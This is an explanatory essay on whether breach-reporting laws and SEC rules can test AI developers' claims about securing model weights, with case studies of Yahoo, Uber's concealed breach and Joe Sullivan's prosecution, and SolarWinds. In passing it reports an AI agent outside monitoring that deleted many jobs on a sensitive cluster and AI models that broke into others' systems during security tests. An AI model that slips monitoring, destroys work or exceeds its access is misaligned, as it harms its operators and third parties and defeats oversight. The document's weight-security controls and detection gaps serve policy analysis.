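# Mandatory breach and incident reporting as a check on AI companies' security claims

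## Security claims about model weights and what an incident report can show

An incident-reporting law requires an organisation to tell an authority, or the people affected, when a specified kind of incident occurs. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, point to long-standing practices of this kind in health care, finance and aviation. In September 2025 California extended the idea to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies publicly claim to protect their models from theft, but outsiders can seldom check. A break-in is one of the few times a real attacker tests that protection, so a duty to report break-ins may let outsiders test the companies' claims after the fact. Whether it does depends on exactly what the companies have claimed, and on how much information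 about an incident reaches people who could compare it with those claims.

### What model weights are and why anyone would steal them

A model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is mostly a very long list of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model's output is good, and the final numbers are the model weights. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a model weight similarly, as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, calls the weights "the essence of the AI's intelligence and capability" in *Activating ASL3 protections*.

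A model's weights are stored in files. Anyone who copies the files and has the chips to run them can use the model without paying for its training or needing anything more from the developer.

Much of what stops a commercial model from helping with, say, a biological weapon sits outside the weights. Developers run classifiers, separate programs that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, have identical weights, but Fable comes with broader blocking and Mythos goes only to invited organisations. A thief who took the weights of either would have the same model without the classifiers. Training also builds some caution into the weights, but someone who holds them can retrain them. The Israeli news site ynet similarly warned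 in *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) that hostile actors could use a stolen model without oversight and get round its safety mechanisms.

On the blogger's reading of its report, Anthropic expects the problem to get harder because computing capacity is spreading across more providers, some less secure than others, and models are improving faster than defences. Stealing the weights also becomes comparatively more attractive each time a developer closes another way of getting at a model's abilities, for instance by checking customers more strictly.

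### Why outsiders can seldom look

Developers withhold full descriptions of their defences because attackers could use them. Anthropic's published history of its security policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes a list of planned controls from October 2024, which the company says it kept general to avoid compromising its defences. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, a 186-page account of the dangers the company sees in its own models, names ten controls on the weights. These include requiring two people to approve access and capping outgoing bandwidth to slow the transfer of large files. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten and did not say which six. A reader therefore knows that most of the controls are qualified, and cannot fully rely on any particular one.

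SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, a document on how they manage severe risks, including how they secure model weights. The law allows such redactions, but the developer must, as far as it safely can, describe what kind of material it cut and justify the cut. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years.

Outside review fills only part of the gap. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for catastrophic risks, a third party checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. Because that review doesn't cover results, it could find everything in order at a company whose weights were easy to steal. The policy also provides for outsiders to read a nearly unredacted Risk Report and publish their opinion of it. This is compulsory when the report covers a model that can automate AI research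 to a specified degree and the redactions are too heavy for a public reader to judge the conclusions. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a formal role in overseeing the policy, may request a review at other times. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so for the August report, and said it should next time.

Some conclusions from security assessments by people with access became public in December 2026. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that assessments put both companies at or below level 3 on a five-level scale from RAND, a US research institute. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), a developer at level 3 can keep out criminal syndicates but cannot reliably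 stop skilled hackers who work for a government. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at that level. The ratings came from two people whom the newspaper did not name. They may well be right, but readers have to take them on trust, as they do the companies' own statements.

### The anatomy of a security claim

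A security claim worth testing specifies what is being protected and from whom. Anthropic's documents contain several such claims, and an incident could be stronger evidence against some than against others.

The best-known claim about the security of model weights concerns AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections that Anthropic switched on in May 2025, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). (RAND uses a different scale, despite the matching number.) Under an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, the test was whether a model was "highly protected against non-state attackers attempting to steal model weights". The August 2026 report specifies that the claim covers criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that chain together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself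 included, can yet stop attackers of that calibre.

The standard's scope has changed before. Until May 2025, the only insiders it excluded were highly sophisticated ones working under a state's control. A revised footnote, effective 14 May, extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Theft by a sophisticated employee acting alone would previously have counted against the standard, but no longer does.

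The second claim, in the current Responsible Scaling Policy, commits Anthropic to less than it may seem to. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, the policy asks developers for a strong argument that individuals and fairly small teams will not become much more dangerous by using the model or stealing its weights. Anthropic expects to meet that test continuously but does not guarantee it. For models that could stand in for scarce experts in designing new weapons, the policy recommends security at roughly RAND's level 4. This recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to it alone. At that threshold, Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3. If a well-funded foreign team stole such a model, the theft would show that the industry had fallen short of the recommendation,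 but not that Anthropic had made a false statement.

Other claims concern a single control, such as a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. These are easier to test because they don't depend on who the attacker is. If one employee gets access to the weights without a second person's approval, the claim is false whatever the employee's motive, unless this control is among the six with a redacted caveat.

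For a claim of the ASL-3 type, an incident is a test only if it involves both the asset and an attacker in scope. Four imaginary incidents:

| Incident | Weights taken? | Attacker in scope? | Bearing on the ASL-3 claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal group copies the weights | Yes | Yes | Counts against it |
| A foreign intelligence service copies the weights, using unknown flaws | Yes | No | None; Anthropic had said it could not stop this |
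| A criminal group copies customer records | No | Yes | Little, unless the same hole led towards the weights |
| A contractor uses a stolen password to put questions to an unreleased model | No | Perhaps | Little; answering questions does not hand over the weights |

Real incidents would be harder to classify than the table implies. Victims often cannot tell a criminal group from a state one, and the company, which holds most of the evidence, has a reason to blame a state. People also disagree about which attackers a security claim covers. An outside critic argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that "corporate espionage" must include spies inside Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and that Anthropic probably could not withstand them and was therefore probably in breach of its own policy. If somebody at one of those firms did steal the weights, people would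 first argue about whether the claim had covered such a thief. "Highly protected" is also a matter of degree. One success in a thousand attempts might be compatible with it and one in three surely is not, but outsiders do not know how many attempts there have been.

### From an intrusion to an informed outsider

Even if the relevant kind of attacker targets the relevant asset, an outsider learns something from it only if the intrusion takes place, the company detects it, it falls within a legal definition, the company reports it, and the report reaches someone who can compare it with the claim.

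A year without reported incidents does not by itself show that a company's protections work, because the record would look the same if nobody had seriously attacked them.

Theft of weights is harder to detect than theft of most valuables, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. The August report describes an AI agent outside Anthropic's monitoring that deleted a large number of computing jobs on a sensitive cluster. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Nothing goes missing when a file is copied, so the company has to catch the copying itself. This is one reason to limit outgoing bandwidth, since weights are large and a slow transfer leaves time to notice it. Anthropic's 2024 list also included decoys, including fake model weights, which no honest employee has a reason to open.

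Outsiders mostly cannot tell how well any of this works, but the detection lag (the time between the start of an intrusion and the victim's discovery of it) can be long. A letter from the office of US Representative Casar discusses incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into other people's systems during security tests. No weights were at stake, and searching test transcripts is a different job from guarding files, but the earliest incident went undetected for roughly three months. OpenAI's disclosure of a similar failure prompted Anthropic's review, which began two days later.

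SB 53's definition of a reportable incident excludes most of the cases that matter for the claims above. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", which include unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights and their exfiltration (copying them out of the systems where they are meant to stay), but only if the access or theft "results in death or bodily injury". If criminals copied the weights and sold them, the theft would not meet that definition until someone was injured or killed as a result. The New York and Illinois laws due to take effect on 1 January 2027 contain the same condition.

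An incident that qualifies may still go unreported. The deadline in the AGORA text of SB 53 is normally 15 days from discovery, so it never applies to a theft that goes undetected. The developer also makes the first decision about whether an event meets the definition, even though a theft of its weights would call its own security claim into question.

Finally, someone has to compare the report with the claim. That person must know what the developer promised, be able to work out what the attacker reached, and be free to say that the two do not match. Kolt and colleagues say that a government recipient must be able to keep secrets, understand the technology, have the authority and resources to respond, and act independently. An office that kept secrets well but did not understand the technology could protect the report and still learn little from it. Since an incident can drop out at any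 of the five points, its chance of getting through all of them can be low even if its chance at each one is fairly good.

### Three routes, and who gets to read

Incidents become public by three routes, which differ in who decides what to disclose. Under a legal duty, the legislature decides in advance what a company must report. In voluntary disclosure, the company decides whether to report, when, and in how much detail. Incidental disclosure occurs when a lawsuit, a prosecution or a leak reveals security information that nobody set out to report. The RAND ratings became public through incidental disclosure.

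Voluntary disclosure has revealed a good deal. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic obtained a key that let them use unreleased models for about two weeks. They did not reach any weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that Anthropic described the episode in its Risk Report, published on 14 August. Two weeks earlier, the company had announced the break-ins by its own models, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). thezvi had been sceptical of Risk Reports but changed position after reading this one, because it contained alarming things that Anthropic did not have to reveal. The praise was conditional on the company not "silently omitting the worst of it". Nobody outside can check that, and a company that left out its worst incident could publish a report that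 looked just as frank.

The companies had also promised little. In a survey with entries up to October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Anthropic had said it would notify the US government if a model needed stronger protection than its second safety level, and Google DeepMind had said it aimed to share information about a model that posed an unmitigated risk to public safety. Neither commitment covers the theft of a model.

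The same survey describes an agreement under which members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, share information with one another, including about threats of unauthorized access to their models. This disclosure is also voluntary, but the public sees none of it. Who decides to disclose is therefore a separate question from who can read the disclosure.

A law can require public notice or a confidential report to an agency. California's SB 53 requires confidential reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which are exempt from the state's public-records law. From 2027, Cal OES will produce a yearly summary of the reports, but it will be anonymized and aggregated, so readers cannot use it to check any one company's security claims.

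A confidential report to an agency can describe the vulnerability an attacker used before it is fixed, which a public notice should not do. But then only a few officials can find out whether the developer's public security claim held up. Kolt and colleagues propose a compromise. Details of how developers train their models would go only to government, while accounts of incidents and near misses would also go to other developers that contribute reports and to independent experts who can keep the information secure. SB 53 lets Cal OES and the state's Attorney General pass reports on to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it does not provide for sending them to outside experts.

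## Breach notification law since 2003 and how completely firms report

California has required companies to disclose certain security breaches since 2003, long before SB 53. The older law, SB 1386, covers only breaches of people's personal data. According to The IT Law Wiki, it was the first data breach notification law, and many states and Congress later used it as a model. It became law in September 2002 and took effect on 1 July 2003, according to Perkins Coie's *Security Breach Notification Chart* (2014). Alabama was the last of the fifty states to pass such a law, in 2018.

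### A law about people's data

SB 1386 applies to state agencies, and to people and businesses operating in California, if they own or license computerized personal information. They must tell a California resident without unreasonable delay when an unauthorized person has acquired, or is reasonably believed to have acquired, the resident's unencrypted information. They may wait if the police need them to, or while they determine the extent of the breach. The legislature required notice because, as it wrote in the bill, victims of identity theft must act quickly to limit the damage.

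In the original law, personal information meant a name together with something like a social security number, a driver's licence number, or an account number and its password. California has widened the definition several times, for example to cover online logins. It has also extended the law to encrypted data when the thief probably took the key as well, as the version in Justia's *2022 California Code* (2022) shows. Since January 2026 companies have had 30 days to send the notice.

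None of these changes extended the duty to model weights. The duty applies to personal data such as names and card numbers, so a thief could copy all of a developer's weights without triggering it. The same is true of source code, training methods and unpublished research, any of which may be worth far more than a customer database. If an intruder took a developer's weights and a spreadsheet of 200 customers' bank details, the developer would have to write to those customers about the spreadsheet but would not have to mention the weights.

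Breach notification laws mainly cover theft of personal data, so they are little help in checking a claim like Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which concerns theft of model weights. The best-known concealed breaches, at Uber and Yahoo, were also thefts of users' data.

### Three rules with other triggers

Later rules added deadlines and new recipients. These include the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law; a rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US listed companies; and the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), a 2022 US federal law under which reports will go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The SEC rule and CIRCIA apply whether or not personal data is involved.

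| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after the organisation becomes aware of it, where feasible | The national data protection authority; also the people affected, if their risk is high | Has applied since May 2018 |
| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | A cyber incident that the company judges to be material | Four business days after that judgement | The public, through an SEC filing | Has applied since December 2023; trade groups want it repealed |
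| CIRCIA | A qualifying cyber incident at a covered organisation, or a ransom payment | 72 hours after the organisation reasonably believes the incident occurred; 24 hours after a payment | CISA | Not yet in effect; the final rule went to the White House on 1 October 2026 |

The GDPR has the same basic limit as SB 1386, but it might cover the theft of some models' weights, because models can memorise parts of their training text, including facts about real people. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. If a stolen model does contain personal data, the developer could have to report the theft as a breach. The developer could argue that the theft posed little risk to any individual, and it might well be right.

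The GDPR also requires organisations to record every personal data breach, including those they decide not to report, so that the regulator can check the decision later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the reporting deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for breaches that pose a high risk. The EU AI Act has separate duties for serious incidents.

The SEC's rule is the most promising of the three for testing security claims. It covers any information on the company's systems, and an incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. If a company mainly sells access to a model, the theft of that model's weights would very likely qualify. Unlike SB 53, the rule would apply even if nobody had been injured, and the public could read the filing.

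Such a theft could still stay out of public view in several ways. The company itself judges whether the theft is material, and the four days run from that judgement, not from the discovery, although the company must not delay the judgement unreasonably. It may leave out technical details that would hamper its response. The US Attorney General can also postpone a filing that would endanger national security or public safety, which might happen if a foreign government stole a leading model. An attempt that got past several controls but did not reach the weights might not be material, even though it could reveal a lot about those controls.

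Banking trade groups petitioned the SEC in 2025 to rescind the rule. According to LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, they argued that public disclosure conflicts with confidential reporting meant to protect critical infrastructure, that the provision for delaying disclosure is too narrow and interferes with investigations, and that companies struggle to tell mandatory disclosures from voluntary ones. Two SEC commissioners had voiced similar concerns. The risk consultancy RANE, however, warned that weaker rules or enforcement might lead some companies to spend less on security.

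SEC chairman Paul Atkins has dropped some of the previous administration's disclosure priorities, but he has not clearly dropped cybersecurity. In January, Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins’ SEC* (2026) reported that lawyers still expected the agency to scrutinise cybersecurity disclosures. The SEC planned to propose changes in autumn 2026 to Regulation S-K, its main set of disclosure requirements. One idea, described in Thomson Reuters' *SEC’s Atkins Says No-Action Policy Shift Yields Few Proxy Season Disruptions*, would let companies omit immaterial information even where a specific item calls for it. This would make little difference to Item 1.05, which already covers only material incidents. It could matter more for annual reports, in which companies must describe how they manage cyber risk.

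CIRCIA is harder to assess because the text of its final rule is not public. CISA proposed a version in April 2024 but missed the October 2025 deadline to finish it (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). On 10 November 2026, the White House review was still pending, and only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA.

CIRCIA applies to critical infrastructure in 16 sectors, according to Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026). One is information technology, and the 2024 proposal would have covered most large companies in that sector, probably including the big AI developers. It also counted a substantial loss of confidentiality as a reportable incident, which ought to include the theft of model weights. But many commenters asked CISA for a narrower rule. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber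 Incident Reporting Rules*, an October 2026 note from the law firm Wiley, lists which organisations and incidents the rule covers among the matters companies could still lobby about. Even a broad final rule would not help the public much, because CIRCIA exempts the reports from freedom-of-information requests.

Some developers may also have reporting duties as government suppliers. Rules nearing completion in October 2026 would require federal contractors to report breaches within 72 hours (Starks 2026, *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data*). But these rules protect sensitive government information, so they would not generally cover a developer's own model weights.

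### Which developers now have to tell investors

Until 2026 the SEC's rule applied to frontier AI mainly through big technology companies such as Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. Two more developers went public that year. SpaceX, which has an AI business, listed in June (Ortutay and Condon, 2026, *Artificial intelligence giant Anthropic files papers to sell shares to the public*). Anthropic filed its registration statement on 26 October (Anthropic, 2026), and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*).

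OpenAI, which is not yet public, confidentially submitted a proposed share offering to the SEC in June, a week after Anthropic announced that it had done the same, according to Law360's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic In Confidentially Filing IPO Plans*. The duty to file reports about cyber incidents starts when a company goes public, not when it makes a confidential submission.

Anthropic's listing is therefore a real change, because the company now has public shareholders who could sue if it concealed a material theft. They invested $81.3 billion at the offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

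One company might have to report a theft that another would not, because materiality depends on the company. Anthropic would find it very hard to argue that the theft of its best model did not matter to investors. Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising, would find it easier to argue this about a Google DeepMind model, although the theft might be just as dangerous to the public.

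### What share prices reveal about hidden attacks

A duty to report works only to the extent that companies comply with it, and nobody can count the attacks that companies successfully hide. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, looked for signs of them in share prices. They compared attacks that companies had disclosed voluntarily with attacks that companies had withheld and outsiders had later discovered. Disclosed attacks were associated with a fall of about 0.7% in the company's market value, and withheld attacks with a fall of about 3.6% in the month they were discovered.

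If companies chose what to disclose without regard to severity, the two groups of attacks should have been about equally bad, and investors should have reacted about equally. The gap suggests that companies disclosed the milder attacks and withheld the worse ones. Companies can do this because investors cannot tell a company that is hiding an attack from one that has not had any. If investors knew for certain that there had been an attack, they would take silence as a sign that it was serious, and the company would gain little by withholding it. Amir and his co-authors estimated from the price falls that managers tend to disclose an attack only when investors already see about a 40% chance that one has happened. The figure is rough because it depends on a model of how managers and investors think.

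The price gap may also exist partly because investors were punishing the concealment as well as the attack. Another possible reason is that severe attacks are more likely to come to light, for instance when stolen data goes on sale. If so, the comparison left out many minor attacks that companies withheld. The study is good evidence that companies withhold bad news, but it does not show what share of attacks they hide.

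In a follow-up, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) looked at whether company insiders traded shares before an attack became public. They found significant trading in cases that companies withheld. Managers were less likely to trade on an attack when state law clearly required them to report it than when disclosure was at their discretion. This evidence is about trading, not how often companies report, but it suggests that a clear reporting trigger changes behaviour. SB 1386 has a fairly clear trigger but leaves out model weights, which the SEC's rule can cover, though its trigger is a matter of judgement.

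Both studies predate the SEC's rule. The number of filings under the rule is a poor measure of its effect. Some companies at first used Item 1.05 to report incidents that they had not found to be material. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, then a senior SEC official, encouraged them to report such incidents under a different item. A later fall in Item 1.05 filings could mean only that companies had followed his advice.

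### How long intruders go unnoticed

Even an honest company can report only the breaches it knows about. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, based its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) on more than 500,000 hours of investigations it carried out in 2025. The median intrusion went undetected for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Companies found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, heard from outside parties in 34%, and heard from the attackers in 14%.

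The overall median lag probably understates how long weight theft would go undetected. Ransomware gangs announce themselves to get paid, and in 44% of ransomware cases the attacker was the first to tell the victim. A spy who has copied a model has good reason to keep quiet. The median lag was 122 days for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who get jobs at foreign companies under false identities and so start with an employee's access.

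These figures also leave out undiscovered intrusions, so the true lags are presumably longer. Frontier developers may be better at detection than Mandiant's typical client, but no public figures show this.

The longer an intrusion goes unnoticed, the more evidence is lost. Many companies keep their system logs for only 90 days. The median espionage victim took 122 days to notice the intrusion, so at least half of the victims with 90-day logs would have lost the records of the first month or more by then. Mandiant's investigators also found attackers deleting logs. An AI developer in that position might know that an intruder had been in systems near the model weights but be unable to establish whether the intruder had copied them.

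A company can meet a short legal deadline and still report a break-in months after it happened. Suppose a spy breaks into a listed developer on 1 January 2027 and the company notices 122 days later, on Monday 3 May. A 72-hour deadline running from discovery would expire that Thursday. If the company takes until Friday 14 May to decide that the incident is material, its SEC filing is due four business days later, on 20 May. If it files that day, it meets the deadline, and investors learn of the break-in 139 days after it happened.

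### Why more reports can mean better detection

The number of reports a company files depends on how many intrusions it suffers, what share of them it detects, and what share of those it reports. Suppose two developers each suffer 20 reportable intrusions in a year, and each reports 80% of the ones it detects. The first detects 15 and reports 12, while the second detects five and reports four. Judging by reports alone, a reader would conclude that the second company was three times as secure, when it is only worse at detecting intrusions. If it improved its monitoring to match the first, its reports would triple even though the number of intrusions stayed the same.

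Kutscher (2026) reports in *M-Trends 2026* that 52% of victims found the evidence of an intrusion themselves in 2025, up from 43% in 2024, and takes the rise as a sign that companies are getting better at seeing what happens on their networks. That may be true, but the percentages cover only intrusions that somebody eventually found.

All of these duties begin only when a company discovers an incident, believes one has occurred or judges it material, so treating every report as a failure would also give companies a reason not to look too hard for incidents.

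How long intrusions went undetected and who discovered them are more informative than how many there were. Twelve intrusions that a company caught itself within days are better evidence of good monitoring than four that it heard about from the police months later. The type of attacker matters too. CISA's new reporting form, which Mascellino describes, includes a question about whether an incident involved an insider threat. The answer would help to show whether a theft was covered by a claim like ASL-3, which excludes sophisticated insiders. For now, though, filling in the form is voluntary for AI developers, and CISA can shield their answers from disclosure.

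## Concealed breaches and the penalties for firms and executives

Yahoo's security staff knew within days that hackers had stolen users' data in December 2014, but the company did not disclose the theft for 21 months. Uber's security staff learned of a theft in autumn 2016 within weeks, but the company kept it quiet for about a year. The authorities penalised both companies and prosecuted Uber's security chief. The court and agency papers from these cases, and from later ones involving the software company SolarWinds, are the best guide to which kinds of concealment American law punishes.

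### Yahoo

According to the SEC (2018), Russian hackers took what Yahoo's security team called its "crown jewels". These included users' names for logging in, their contact details and dates of birth, their passwords in encrypted form, and the questions and answers that Yahoo used to confirm who they were. The theft affected more than 500 million accounts, according to Willkie's *SEC Fines Yahoo $35 Million for Failure to Disclose 2014 Data Breach* (2018).

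Senior managers and company lawyers heard about the theft, but the SEC found that Yahoo failed to investigate it properly or adequately consider whether investors should know. Yahoo also did not tell its auditors or outside lawyers, who might have insisted on disclosure. In its quarterly and annual reports, Yahoo continued to warn that data breaches were a risk without disclosing the enormous one it had just suffered.

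Yahoo disclosed the breach in September 2016, while it was selling its main business to Verizon. During the sale talks, it had addressed past exposures of user data but left this one out, according to Shearman's *SEC Issues $35 Million Fine For Alleged Failure To Disclose Data Breach*. Yahoo lost 3% of its market value, or nearly $1.3 billion, after the disclosure and later had to cut the price to Verizon by $350 million. A second, larger breach, which Yahoo announced in December, probably contributed to the price cut.

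In April 2018 Yahoo, by then renamed Altaba, agreed to pay $35 million to settle SEC charges of fraud based on negligence, which does not require proof that anyone meant to deceive. It neither admitted nor denied the findings. This was the SEC's first penalty against a listed company over the disclosure of a breach, according to Davis Polk's *With $35 Million Fine, SEC Shows Late Cyberbreach Disclosure Can Result in*. Yahoo had also agreed to pay shareholders $80 million to settle a lawsuit.

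These two payments total $115 million, about a third of the reduction in the sale price. Suppose that prompt disclosure would have cost Yahoo the same $350 million. Concealment would then cost $465 million if it failed and nothing if it worked, so it would be cheaper on average unless the chance of exposure was above about 75%. This rough calculation leaves out legal fees and damage to the company's reputation, among other things, and Yahoo's managers may never have made one like it. But it suggests that a penalty of this size would not by itself deter a company that expected to keep the breach secret.

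### Uber's second breach

Uber's case began with an earlier breach in 2014, when a hacker found a login key in publicly visible code on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. The hacker used the key to open Uber's data store at Amazon Web Services and download sensitive information about tens of thousands of drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, began investigating Uber's security practices and whether Uber had made deceptive statements about them.

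Uber hired Joe Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor of computer crime, as its chief security officer in 2015. He gave the FTC a presentation on Uber's security and supervised at least two of the company's official statements to the agency. On 4 November 2016 he testified to the FTC on topics including how Uber stored its keys and encrypted its data.

Ten days later, Sullivan received an email from a hacker. According to court papers in the *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), intruders had entered Uber's private GitHub account, found the same type of key, and downloaded the names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people. *Did a former Uber executive’s conviction just make the CISO job harder?* (Carpenter, 2022) reports that the breach involved 57 million accounts in all. The downloaded data was unencrypted, which showed that Uber had made a false claim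 when it told the FTC that it encrypted its private data on Amazon's servers.

Uber's staff saw the problem immediately. In a shared log of the response, someone commented that Sullivan "was just deposed on this specific topic", and Sullivan wrote that the breach might "play very badly" given Uber's earlier assertions. He told a subordinate, "This can't get out."

Uber ran a bug bounty programme, which paid outsiders to find and report security flaws. Craig Clark, an Uber lawyer who reported to Sullivan, testified that Sullivan asked how to fit the breach into this programme. Uber paid the hackers $100,000, ten times its usual maximum bounty, and had them sign a non-disclosure agreement stating that they had not taken or stored any data. Clark pointed out that the statement was wrong and testified that Sullivan answered that "it would stay".

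Sullivan told Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, about the deal. He did not tell Uber's general counsel, though he told colleagues that he had. Sullivan also approved new statements to the FTC that Uber encrypted the data. When Dara Khosrowshahi replaced Kalanick in 2017, Sullivan told the new chief executive that the hackers had downloaded nothing. Khosrowshahi found out the truth, fired Sullivan and made the breach public.

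The FTC did not discover Uber's breach on its own, even though it was investigating an almost identical one throughout the concealment. Yahoo's breach came out during the sale of the company, and Uber's came out after a change of chief executive. A company with stable owners and managers might have kept either breach secret for longer.

The FTC withdrew a settlement it had already accepted from Uber and wrote a new one with more reporting duties. In September 2018, Uber agreed to pay $148 million to all fifty states and the District of Columbia, which had accused it of breaking their breach notification and consumer protection laws.

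### The prosecution of Joe Sullivan

A federal grand jury indicted Sullivan in 2020 for obstruction of an agency proceeding and misprision of a felony. Prosecutors later added three counts of wire fraud but dropped them before trial.

Obstruction carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors had to prove that a federal agency had a proceeding under way, that Sullivan knew of it, and that he intentionally and "corruptly" tried to influence or impede it. Acting corruptly means acting with an improper purpose, and by statute this can include withholding information as well as lying. The attempt doesn't have to succeed, and obstruction doesn't have to be the defendant's main aim, as long as it is a substantial one.

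Misprision means concealing somebody else's felony, and carries up to three years. The felony in this case was the hackers' own, breaking into Uber's computers to obtain information or conspiring to extort money from the company. Prosecutors had to prove five things:

- the hackers committed a federal felony;
- Sullivan knew what they had done;
- he knew that it was a felony, meaning a crime punishable by more than a year in prison;
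- he did not tell the authorities;
- he took some active step to hide the crime.

The misprision statute requires both concealing a felony and failing to report it. The appeals court's opinion joins the two with "or", which would make silence enough, but the trial judge told the jury that it had to find an act of concealment. In Sullivan's case, the payment and the non-disclosure agreement were such acts. There was also evidence that Sullivan knew the hack was a felony, because he had once signed a plea agreement in a hacking case that gave the maximum sentence as five years.

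The jury convicted Sullivan of both crimes on 5 October 2022. Prosecutors asked for prison, but in May 2023 Judge William Orrick sentenced him to three years' probation, a $50,000 fine and 200 hours of community service. The judge warned that the next defendant in a similar case would go to prison, even one who "had the character of Pope Francis".

On appeal, Sullivan argued that the non-disclosure agreement had retroactively authorised the hackers' access, leaving no felony to conceal. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected this in March 2025, ruling that authorisation depends on whether an intruder has permission at the moment of access. The judges pointed out that if companies could grant or withdraw permission later, hackers could steal data and then demand immunity along with the ransom, and companies could make criminals of researchers they had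 invited in.

Sullivan also argued that the judge should have told the jury to look for a "nexus" between his conduct and the FTC's investigation. The nexus test requires that the conduct be naturally likely to obstruct the proceeding and that the defendant know this. The test protects people whose ordinary work merely might affect an investigation. The government first denied that the obstruction statute required a nexus, but conceded during the appeal that it did. The Ninth Circuit held that the jury instructions already implied a nexus, because there was only one proceeding and Sullivan knew about it.

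The appeals court refused to rehear the case in November 2025, and Sullivan asked the Supreme Court to hear it. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, his lawyers Swaminathan, Waldman and Cariello (2026) wrote that he was convicted "for the crime of doing his job". They said that 31 other employees knew about the incident as it unfolded, including Kalanick and the in-house lawyer who managed the FTC proceeding, and that the team documented everything. They also said that nobody at Uber suggested telling the FTC, and that the trial produced no proof that Sullivan had lied to the agency. They quoted Judge Orrick's remark at sentencing that the payment and the agreement were "part of the ability to solve the problem".

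Sauer, Duva and Laing (2026) replied for the government in *Brief for the United States in Opposition* that hiding the breach was illegal whether or not it was part of Sullivan's job. They added that it evidently wasn't part of his job, because Uber fired him for it. They took the judge's remark to mean only that the effort to contain the breach had worked.

The defence is right that the deal helped to protect the drivers, since nobody seems to have spread their data. But the deal also kept the breach from the FTC, and the law does not require obstruction to be the only motive. The claim that Sullivan never lied to the agency is hard to reconcile with the Ninth Circuit's account, in which he approved statements about encryption after learning that some of the data was unencrypted. He is not innocent just because colleagues also knew, though the number who did makes it look unfair that only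 he stood trial.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 29 June 2026, so the conviction stands (Supreme Court, *Order List*, 2026). Because the government now accepts the nexus requirement, future juries may hear more about it. That could make obstruction somewhat harder to prove when the link to an investigation is less obvious.

### SolarWinds and four companies caught in the same campaign

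In 2020 the public learned that attackers linked to Russia had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, SolarWinds' network management software, and used it to enter some customers' systems. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, accusing them of concealing security weaknesses before the attack and playing down the attack afterwards.

A federal judge threw out most of the SEC's case in July 2024, including the claims about how SolarWinds described the attack. Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025) describes what survived as a narrow set of fraud claims. They concerned a security statement on the company's website that told customers about its password rules and access controls. The SEC said SolarWinds staff knew the statement was false.

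The surviving claims matter more to AI developers than the rest of the case. The statement described SolarWinds' security, much as a developer might describe how it guards model weights. The judge accepted that it could mislead investors even though SolarWinds had written it for customers. The SEC did not need to show that the false statement had caused the attack.

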